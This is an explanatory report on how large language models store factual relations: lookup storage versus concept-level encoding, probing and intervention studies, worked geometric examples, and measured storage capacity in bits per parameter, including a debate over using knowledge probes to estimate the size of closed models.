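# Concept-level encoding and memorisation in large language models: the argument from model size and tests on unseen relations

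## Background: facts, relations and vectors in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. These models answer factual questions, including questions about how two things relate. A current model will correctly answer that a whale is larger than a teapot, although quite possibly no text in its training data compared the two. People seldom write such comparisons down. Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016), in *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, remarked that even a statement that cars are bigger than oranges would be hard to find.

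A language model might answer that a whale is larger than a teapot by retrieving a stored entry for that pair, which is lookup storage. Or it might store a description of each thing, including something like its size, and compute the comparison when a question requires it, which is concept-level encoding. The difference matters because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of things. For example, 999 rivers have 999 lengths but form 498,501 pairs.

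Bagherinezhad and colleagues wrote a program that clearly works in the second way. It estimates a probability distribution over sizes for each object from web searches and photographs, and it compares two objects by comparing their distributions. Photographs rarely show a sofa next to a tree, but they show cats with each, so the program can use the cat to compare the two. It was right on 83.5% of about 500 comparisons, against 63.4% for a text-based method. Anyone can read the sizes directly from this program, but nobody entered sizes into a language model and its parameters have no labels, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it holds.

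A model can answer correctly by relying on surface cues, so a correct answer is not enough to show that it used the relevant facts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions such as which of two rivers was longer or which of two cities had more people, using mostly pairs that web pages never compare. The models also had to give the lengths and populations themselves. Ranking the two items by a model's own numbers gave the right answer more often than asking it directly, so the models could produce usable numbers and still fail to use them. The order in which the question named the two items affected the answers most. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. The items' fame and the words that tend to appear near their names had weaker effects.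 The largest models in the study, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own numbers. A small model might answer that a whale is larger just because "whale" often appears near words for large things.

In *oLMpics*, a set of tests from 2019, models completed sentences about the sizes of two objects with "larger" or "smaller". RoBERTa-Large mostly chose correctly, and its mistakes clustered among objects of similar size, which is roughly what one would expect if it were comparing approximate sizes. But when one of the objects was the sun, it mostly output "larger" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

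### Inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Both have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and split the name "Pietro Mennea" into four tokens: Piet, ro, Men and nea.

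Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learns in training. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings. Embeddings can also reflect relationships between words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives an example from Word2Vec, a system from 2013. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest vector to the result is the one for "queen".

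The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, and the vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. The update is a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between positions. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as often transforming it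 and retrieving facts. After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Next-token training compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens with the token that actually came next, then adjusts all the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of a similar kind, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Neither procedure has a separate step for storing facts, so any facts a model stores are there because storing them improved its predictions.

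### Triples, bits and the two sources of an answer

Researchers usually write a fact as a relation triple of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Paris, capital of, France) or (whale, larger than, teapot). *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) defines factual recall as producing the right object from a prompt that contains the subject and the relation. Some facts change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) adds the year as a fourth element.

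Stored information is measured in bits. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed measuring the information in a message by its probability. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and the name of one country drawn at random from 196 carries about 7.6. The probability depends on everything already known. If nothing is known about two rivers, the statement that the first is longer carries one bit, but it carries none if both lengths are known. A system that stores the lengths therefore needs no extra space for the comparisons, provided it can compute them.

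A model can take a fact from its parameters (in-weights knowledge) or from its prompt (in-context knowledge). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) makes the same distinction between two kinds of learning. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that the length of text the model can take in limits it. Fine-tuning can move material from the prompt into the parameters. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both kinds of knowledge on one scale, by counting the bits that each saves the model on new questions.

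A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes tests of this on 31 models, using countries' capitals. Adding coherent text that supported the prompt's claim made every model more likely to follow the prompt. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated prose about biology raised reliance on the prompt by up to 63.8 percentage points in one family of models, Pythia, but had no consistent effect in the others. Any test of what the parameters hold therefore has to keep the answer, and strong hints of it, out of the prompt.

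### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues traced how a language model gets from a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" to the next token, "Apple". For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the answer. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers.

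These results and further experiments gave a three-stage account. First, in a step called enrichment, MLP blocks in the early layers add attributes to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues translated that state back into vocabulary tokens and found Marvel, Avenger, comics and Stark near the top for "Iron Man". At the peak, close to half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP blocks, ten layers at a time, reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Second, information about the relation reaches the last position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers, acting at the last position, extract the attribute that the relation calls for from the subject's enriched state.

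This extraction by attention occurred in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, so the account covers most cases but not all. Where it occurred, the correct token had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state beforehand, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute. Attention heads also seem to store some of the links between subjects and answers, since the parameters of some head already mapped the subject to the answer in 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's.

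Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) keep this outline in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They describe enrichment as a lookup that depends largely on the subject's name, followed by a selection from the enriched state that depends on the relation. They use this to explain why linear relation decoders, which predict an object from a subject's vector using a matrix and an offset, succeed for some relations and fail for others.

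The order of events now also has more direct support. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the hidden state at the last position from one prompt into another, in four models. With a state from a prompt about the language of France, a model processing "the capital of France" switched its answer to "French". With a state from a prompt about the capital of Japan, it switched to "Tokyo". Transfer of the relation began to work 10 to 16 layers before transfer of the subject. As a control, Agarwal used the state from a prompt about the language of *Japan*. At the best layer, the models answered "French" in 79% to 86% of these cases and gave the donor prompt's own answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%. This indicates that in the middle layers the last position carries the relation in a form that works with a different subject. Information about the subject was already available at the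 subject's own position but had not yet reached the last position, where it controls the output.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that GPT-type models rely heavily on early MLP blocks, whereas Qwen-type models concentrate factual associations more in attention. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that several mechanisms contribute additively. For facts that change with time, Niwa and colleagues found two parallel routes, and most questions involve both. The year in the prompt can alter the subject's hidden state, or the last position can read the year directly.

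Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, go furthest in disputing the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers, which they call simplistic and misleading. They searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before a model can give the right answer. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B (counting the embedding as one), and often skipped layers. For roughly four facts in five, a second set of layers was also enough. They found these second sets by intervening on the models, however, and leave open whether a model uses them in ordinary operation.

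These experiments mainly show when and where a model assembles an answer. They show much less about the form in which it stores the facts, because either a table with an entry for "Iron Man" or a compact description from which the attributes follow would produce enrichment. The experiments also did not withhold any relationships from training, so they cannot show what a model does with a pair that was absent from its training data.

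### Probing and intervention

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property from the vector. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds an offset. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied a method of this kind to questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They took the hidden state at the last token of each name and fitted a linear model with five components to predict the person's birth year. The model accounted for more than 80% of the variation in birth years, and the method did as well for years of death and the latitudes of places.

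This shows that a birth year can be read from the vector, but not that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which word is which. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, which test how well the probe learns random labels for words. Even a probe that passes may have picked up information left over from earlier processing that, as Barez and colleagues stress, no later step uses. Lehmann and colleagues' river questions show something similar in a model's answers, since a model can give the lengths of two rivers when asked but contradict them when comparing the rivers.

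An intervention tests for use. The researcher changes the vector, lets the model carry on and watches the output. El-Shangiti and colleagues took the main direction *v* that their linear model had found and added a multiple of it to the hidden state *h* of the second name:

*h* ← *h* + α *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here α sets the size of the push. If the model answers from the birth year along that direction, the push should change some of its answers. It did so more often than an equivalent push in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the push changed answers only slightly more often than a random one, but the model got only 56% of those comparisons right even with the best of ten prompts. The birth-year result is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence that it compares two years, because the measure counts every changed answer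 and does not check whether a later birth year changed the answer the right way.

Interventions also have limits. Pushing a vector along one direction can disturb several features at once, so a changed answer shows that the push had an influence but doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information a probe found in the vector, then check whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the model was using that information. If it doesn't, Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold the same information elsewhere. This is a real possibility, since Hochman and colleagues found backup routes.

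## Lookup storage and concept-level encoding

Experiments can distinguish lookup storage from concept-level encoding only if both are precisely defined. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) give useful definitions in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They treat a set of facts as a graph in which each item is a point and each fact in the training data is a line between two points. Given an item *u*, a model that has learned the graph scores every other item *v*, and a high score makes *v* a likely next token.

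In lookup storage, which they call associative memory, the score is

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ W Φ(*v*)

Here Φ(*u*) and Φ(*v*) are the vectors for the two items and W is a matrix. The vectors are arbitrary, like addresses, and any two of them are at right angles or nearly so, so one vector contains no information about another. W holds all the facts as a sum with one term, Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ, for each stored pair. The score is high for those pairs and close to zero for all others.

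Geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no W:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

The dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The vectors themselves now have to encode the facts. The definition also requires the score to reflect how close two items are in the graph when no line joins them directly.

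### A worked example

Suppose a tram line has six stops, A to F, and the only facts about it in the training data are which stops are next to each other (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F). Ten of the fifteen possible pairs never appear.

In lookup storage, each stop has a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). W is a six-by-six grid with a 1 in the cell for each pair of neighbours, in both directions, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying W by Φ(A) picks out the first row of the grid, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying that row by Φ(C) picks out its third number, so the score for A with C is 0. The score for A with F is also 0.

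For geometric memory, we can place the stops on a half circle at 30-degree intervals. A is at (1, 0), B at (0.87, 0.5), C at (0.5, 0.87), D at (0, 1), E at (−0.5, 0.87) and F at (−0.87, 0.5). The score for A with C is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5, and for A with F it is −0.87.

| Pair | In the training data? | Lookup score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | no | 0 | 0.5 |
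| A and D | no | 0 | 0 |
| A and E | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| A and F | no | 0 | −0.87 |

Both schemes fit the data, since any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.87 recovers exactly the five pairs of neighbours. Only the geometric scores show that A is closer to C than to F, which no training example stated. This arrangement is hand-made, and a model would have to find one like it from the five pairs alone. (Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that small trained models do so, often without any obvious pressure to.)

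In the geometric version, each stop scores higher with itself (1) than with its neighbours, so a real network has to suppress the self-match. This version is also less exact. With 60 stops spaced 3 degrees apart, neighbours would score 0.9986 and stops two apart 0.9945, so a small error in the vectors would be enough to confuse the two.

### What each kind costs

Noroozizadeh and colleagues put the size of lookup storage at |E| log₂|V| bits, where |E| is the number of stored pairs and |V| is the number of items, because each pair needs an entry that identifies one item out of |V|. The size doubles if the model must store both directions. Geometric memory needs |V| × *m* × log₂Δ bits, where *m* is the number of coordinates in each vector and Δ is the number of distinct values that a coordinate must be able to take.

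For the tram line, lookup takes 5 × log₂6, or about 13 bits. The geometric version, with two coordinates and six values for each, takes about 31. Noroozizadeh and colleagues get a similar result for a closed loop of items. By their formulas, a loop of 1,000 items would take about 10,000 bits as a lookup and 18,000 as a geometry. So concept-level encoding doesn't always take less storage, because a list of relationships is already short when each item has only a couple of them.

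When every item has a relationship to every other, however, concept-level encoding can take much less storage than a lookup table. For the 999 rivers of the earlier example, a table of which river is longer needs 498,501 bits, even at one bit per pair. Storing each river's place in the order of length takes about 10 bits per river, or roughly 10,000 bits in all, and is enough to work out which of any two rivers is longer.

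### What the matrix does and does not show

A system whose formula contains a matrix is not necessarily lookup storage. Programs that fill gaps in databases of facts often use a matrix. *Language Modelling Completes Knowledge Graph Structures* describes several, including RESCAL, whose formula it gives as *s*ᵀP*o*, where *s* and *o* are the vectors for subject and object and P is a matrix for the relation. This has the same shape as the lookup formula, but RESCAL learns the vectors and uses one P for every subject-object pair that the relation covers.

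The relation "larger than" shows why a matrix can be necessary. A plain dot product gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot distinguish "a whale is larger than a teapot" from the reverse. If each item has the vector (length in metres, 1) and P has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the score is the subject's length minus the object's. A 25-metre whale scores 24.8 against a 0.2-metre teapot, and the teapot scores −24.8 against the whale. P has four numbers however many items there are, and none of them is specific to an item. This is concept-level encoding, in which adding an item means adding a vector, whereas in lookup storage adding a fact means changing W.

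Noroozizadeh and colleagues also have a broader definition, which counts a memory as geometric when a diagonal matrix sits between the two vectors, when the structure appears in a later layer instead of the token embeddings, or when only a probe can extract the relationships between distant items. This definition is more realistic for large models, but it makes lookup storage harder to establish, because a researcher who finds no structure may have used the wrong probe or looked in the wrong layer.

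### Cases in between

Some systems store facts pair by pair and still give answers about new pairs, because their vectors are not quite arbitrary. Suppose W contains an entry for "a car is larger than a sofa", and the vectors for "van" and "car" have a dot product of 0.8. Putting "van" into the lookup formula then gives 0.8 of the full score for "a van is larger than a sofa", so the system answers by similarity to a stored case. Noroozizadeh and colleagues class nearest-neighbour models, which work this way, as lookup tables because they have to keep every example. The guesses can be wrong when the similarity between vectors doesn't reflect size. If "toy car" also overlaps with "car", the same entry will lead the system to answer that a toy car is larger than a sofa.

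With property-level encoding, a model can use the property "France" in its vector for Lyon to answer questions about the city's country, currency, calling code and main language, provided it also stores the last three for France. Storing those four relations separately for 1,000 cities takes 4,000 entries. Storing a country for each city and three facts for each of 196 countries takes 1,588. Such a model could give Lyon's currency even if no training text mentioned it, but it could not name Lyon's mayor. It would also be wrong where a city differs from its country, as French-speaking Geneva does from mostly German-speaking Switzerland. Later experiments on linear relation decoders suggest that property-level encoding is common.

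#### Attributes packed into the subject's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, analyse a scheme that is harder to classify. Each of N subjects has one attribute for each of R relations. The researchers assign the attributes at random, so knowing one fact does not help predict another. Each attribute has a code of +1s and −1s. In their construction, a subject's vector is the codes for its R attributes laid end to end, for example a code for a birthplace, then one for an occupation, then one for a language.

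A small MLP receives this vector along with the number *j* of the relation in the question. For each block ℓ of the vector it computes a penalty of 2|*j* − ℓ|, which is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for the others. Then it turns each coordinate *x* of the block into

max(0, *x* − penalty) − max(0, −*x* − penalty)

With no penalty, this returns *x*. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are 0, since *x* is always +1 or −1. Only the code for the requested attribute remains. The MLP works as a selector and contains no facts about any subject.

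Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer models to see whether training would produce a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction needs vectors of 1,153 coordinates, but a trained model memorised all 65,536 facts with only 128. At that size the codes must overlap, or superpose, because they cannot have separate blocks. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, which forced the facts into the other parameters, the model needed 512 coordinates. The required vector length grew only with the logarithm of N when the subject vectors were trained, and much faster when they were frozen. Training the subject vectors reduces the model's width but not its total storage, because every subject still needs its own vector and the total number of parameters is similar.

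The best evidence that the MLP acts as a selector comes from replacing the facts after training. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. With no further training, the MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly. If it had stored the old facts itself, it should have performed at chance.

The errors also differed between the two kinds of storage. In models with vectors too short to hold everything (24 to 48 coordinates), 78% to 84% of wrong answers were another attribute of the same subject, as if a model asked for someone's birthplace gave their occupation. Only 0.37% of random errors would be of this kind. At similar accuracy, models with frozen vectors made this mistake much less often. In one comparison, it accounted for 39% of their wrong answers, against 84% for the other models.

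This fits half of the definition of concept-level encoding, because the facts are in a description of the subject and a general procedure reads them out. But if training omitted one subject's sixteenth attribute, the other fifteen would not help, and the model could only guess. Storing facts in the vectors therefore does not mean that the model can work out new ones.

In the same experiment, a linear map fitted for each relation on some subjects read the attributes of other subjects almost perfectly. Those subjects were new to the map, but the model had trained on all of their facts. Decoding success of this kind shows that a model stores a relation in a uniform format, but it is not evidence about relationships missing from the training data.

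It is less certain how far the scheme describes large language models. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to the subjects' hidden states in three pretrained models, using facts from Wikipedia that each model knew. The probes' first choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. That fits the scheme, but they did not intervene on these models. The scheme also scales poorly to chained questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?" To hold all the answers in advance, a vector needs room for about R^k codes for chains of *k* steps, unless the model can write out the intermediate answers.

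### Hard cases

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme form of lookup storage, a machine that holds every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence. He therefore held that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that Block is wrong about this and that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence.

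The machine is lookup storage whether or not it counts as intelligent. It would say that a whale is larger than a teapot only because its programmers had included that exchange. If they had anticipated every question, no list of questions would show that it was using a lookup table, but someone who controlled the table's contents could easily show this by leaving some exchanges out.

Block also considered the objection that such a machine is impossible. By a rough estimate, it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that logical possibility was enough, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta makes a similar calculation for a real language model, Pythia 12B, and finds that a table with an output for every possible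 input would take about 10^9641 bytes, while the model takes about 40 billion. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whose argument about machine consciousness the post criticises, gave much the same answer as Block: a thought experiment does not require a table anyone could build.

Size is clearly relevant to how an actual model stores facts. These numbers rule out a table of whole conversations, but not a table of relation triples. A model could use one entry, such as (Paris, capital of, France), to answer thousands of differently worded questions, so it could process language in a general way and still look up each fact separately.

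A list of rivers sorted by length is concept-level encoding for the relation "longer than", even though it looks like a table and using it means looking up two entries. Each entry describes one river by its position, and the comparisons follow from those positions. Adding one river to a list of 999 provides the answers to 999 new comparisons. The description is very limited, and the list does not show which country a river is in or how much longer one river is than another.

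Suppose that a system stores only the 998 comparisons between neighbours in that list, each as a separate pair. This is lookup storage, but a system that can chain entries could still work out that the first river is longer than the third. A correct answer about an unstored pair may therefore come from lookup plus reasoning. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that training rarely teaches a model to chain many lookups internally, though chaining is easier for a model that writes out its steps.

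Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't infer them from an understanding of the person and has to store about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) for each one. It can store them in a table or in the vectors that represent people, but both versions fail equally on a birthday that training omits. Failure on such a relation is therefore not evidence against concept-level encoding. But a model that represents two birthdays as positions in the calendar can work out from them which comes first and how many days apart they are.

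### Different storage for different relations

Since relations differ this much, there is little reason to expect a model to store them all in the same way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think the lookup view is sufficient for independent facts, but that the geometric view becomes necessary when facts depend on each other. They suspect that ordinary language models mix the two kinds of storage, and say it is unclear how to separate them in a network with many layers.

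Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the two could combine even for a single fact, with lookup occurring during enrichment and the geometric account describing the resulting enriched state. In their tests on OLMo-3-7B, a linear relation decoder reproduced the model's own answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Almost every person in the data has a different father, so the right name is one of hundreds, and the gap therefore does not prove that there are two kinds of storage. It does show that results for one relation do not reliably predict results for another.

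## Storage capacity in bits per parameter

Every kind of storage described so far uses the model's parameters, which have finite capacity. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits. Trained models store much less than that per parameter, and researchers have to measure how much less by experiment.

Researchers measure capacity with random data because a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Suppose a researcher draws each token of a text at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that each one carries 11 bits (log₂ 2,048). An untrained model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,048. If training raises that probability to one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the parameters must hold the other 10. The sum of these reductions in uncertainty over the whole text is the number of bits the model has memorised. The researcher repeats the measurement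 with larger and larger datasets until the total stops rising. That maximum, divided by the number of parameters, is the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

### Made-up biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity with biographies of up to 10 million fictional people. A program randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and pronoun, a total of 47.6 bits per person, and wrote the biographies from a large set of sentence templates. The capacity measurement counts only the information in the names and attributes, so a stock phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" adds nothing to it.

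The models followed the GPT-2 design and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored a little over 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Removing every MLP block also made little difference, which suggests that attention can store facts too. With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

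The models had a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter whether the wording of the biographies varied or was fixed, but the wording affected whether they could use what they had stored. When it varied, a little fine-tuning could teach the models to answer questions such as when a given person was born. A model trained on only one wording of each biography could memorise the text and still answer almost no questions about it.

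### Random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of 64 random tokens instead of English text. Each sequence contained 704 bits. Their models also followed the GPT-2 design, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. A model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the space each parameter occupied but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. All of these figures are lower bounds, since better training might have stored more.

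Differences in method may explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model trained on a million-sequence dataset processed each sequence about 2,000 times. The biography models had fewer exposures, and they also had to learn to write English sentences, which the bit count doesn't include.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter, from a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues but with random labels to memorise. Capacity grew roughly linearly with model size in all three studies, so the proportionality looks solid. However, the constant depends on the set-up and was measured in models far smaller than those in commercial use, so applying it to a model with billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

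### When the data exceed capacity

Once a model trained on random data reaches its capacity, the total number of bits it stores stays flat as the dataset grows, so the average number stored per sequence falls.

Real text has patterns that help a model predict a sentence without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text, and counted as memorised only the information about a training text that the reference model lacked. They trained on datasets of different sizes, each containing deduplicated 64-token passages from web pages.

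With small datasets, the models memorised a great deal about individual passages and did poorly on new text. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the models' capacity. Once the dataset exceeded capacity, performance improved quickly and the models memorised less about individual passages. Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages to complete. Models trained on very small datasets could complete all of them, while those trained on the largest datasets completed them hardly more often than unseen passages, so their remaining successes reflected general knowledge of text.

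The timing suggests that a full model has to share information between examples, and Morris and colleagues mention this as one theory. Whether full capacity causes generalisation is a separate question, discussed later.

### Theoretical limits

A counting argument shows why arbitrary facts need space in proportion to their number. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, use it to argue that models should look facts up in external databases. A model with P parameters of *b* bits each can be in at most 2^(*b*P) different states. If any combination of facts is possible, each combination needs a state of its own. For N names, where attribute *a* can take V_a values, this gives

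P ≥ (N / *b*) × Σ log₂ V_a

where the sum runs over the attributes. In their test data, each person had a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values. That makes 31.2 bits per person. Small models, with up to 600,000 parameters, needed about 8 extra parameters for each extra fact to recall 95% of them, or 33 per person. This works out at roughly 1 bit per parameter.

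The argument does not depend on how the model stores the facts. The same limit applies to a lookup table and to a set of vectors describing people, as long as the facts are independent of one another.

Lookup storage can also come close to that limit. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves this for the lookup matrix W of the previous section, giving each item a random vector with *d* coordinates and length 1. The correct answer to a question gets a score of 1 from its own term in W. Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so every other stored fact adds a small error of about 1/*d*, the product of two dot products of about 1/√*d* each. With N facts, the errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is about √N/*d*.

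The correct answer therefore stands out as long as N is well below *d*², the number of parameters in W. With 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 facts, the typical error is about 0.1 against a correct score of 1. Vectors at right angles to each other would produce no errors, but only 1,000 of them fit in that space. Allowing a little interference lets the table hold many more entries.

Nichani and colleagues extend the result to a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. For S subjects and R relations, it can reach perfect accuracy if the number of either attention or MLP parameters grows in proportion to S × R, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes random token vectors and relations that share no answers, and it shows only that suitable parameters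 exist.

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analysed a few steps of training on a similar but simpler task in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. Training reached the best possible capacity when the input sequences were short, but longer sequences required more parameters or more examples.

An efficient lookup table's capacity would also grow in proportion to its size, so these measurements do not favour concept-level encoding.

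### Estimating the size of closed models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used factual questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. If arbitrary facts need a minimum amount of space, a model that knows more of them should have more parameters. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and the hardest asks what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Li fitted a line relating scores to the logarithm of model size for 89 models of known size, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The first version gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

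Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main faults. The original paper deducted a point for each wrong answer and stated that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more, and flattened the fitted line, so the same gain in score implied a larger increase in size. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. They took the change as a sign that the method was unstable, and also had little confidence in their own figure.

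Different scoring choices put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li agreed in the comments under their post that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the treatment of negative scores irrelevant, and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Its range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Refusals are a further problem, because the scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus drops from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

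The findings about models of known size are more reliable. In the revised version, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models score no higher on these obscure facts than older models of the same size, even though they do much better on reasoning tests. Both patterns held up when critics checked them. They are consistent with the idea that better training methods cannot store the same number of arbitrary facts in fewer parameters.

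However, the scores can't be converted into bits per parameter, and a model may miss a question because the fact was rare in its training data, not because it had run out of capacity. For well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time, which Li attributes to texts mentioning the name far more often.

### One model size in bits

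The measured rates give quite different totals for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits |

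At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 1.75 gigabytes of arbitrary information, while its parameters take up 14 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. That is enough for about 1.6 billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this capacity exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate at 20.5 billion words in total. Their belief rests on a guess that a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

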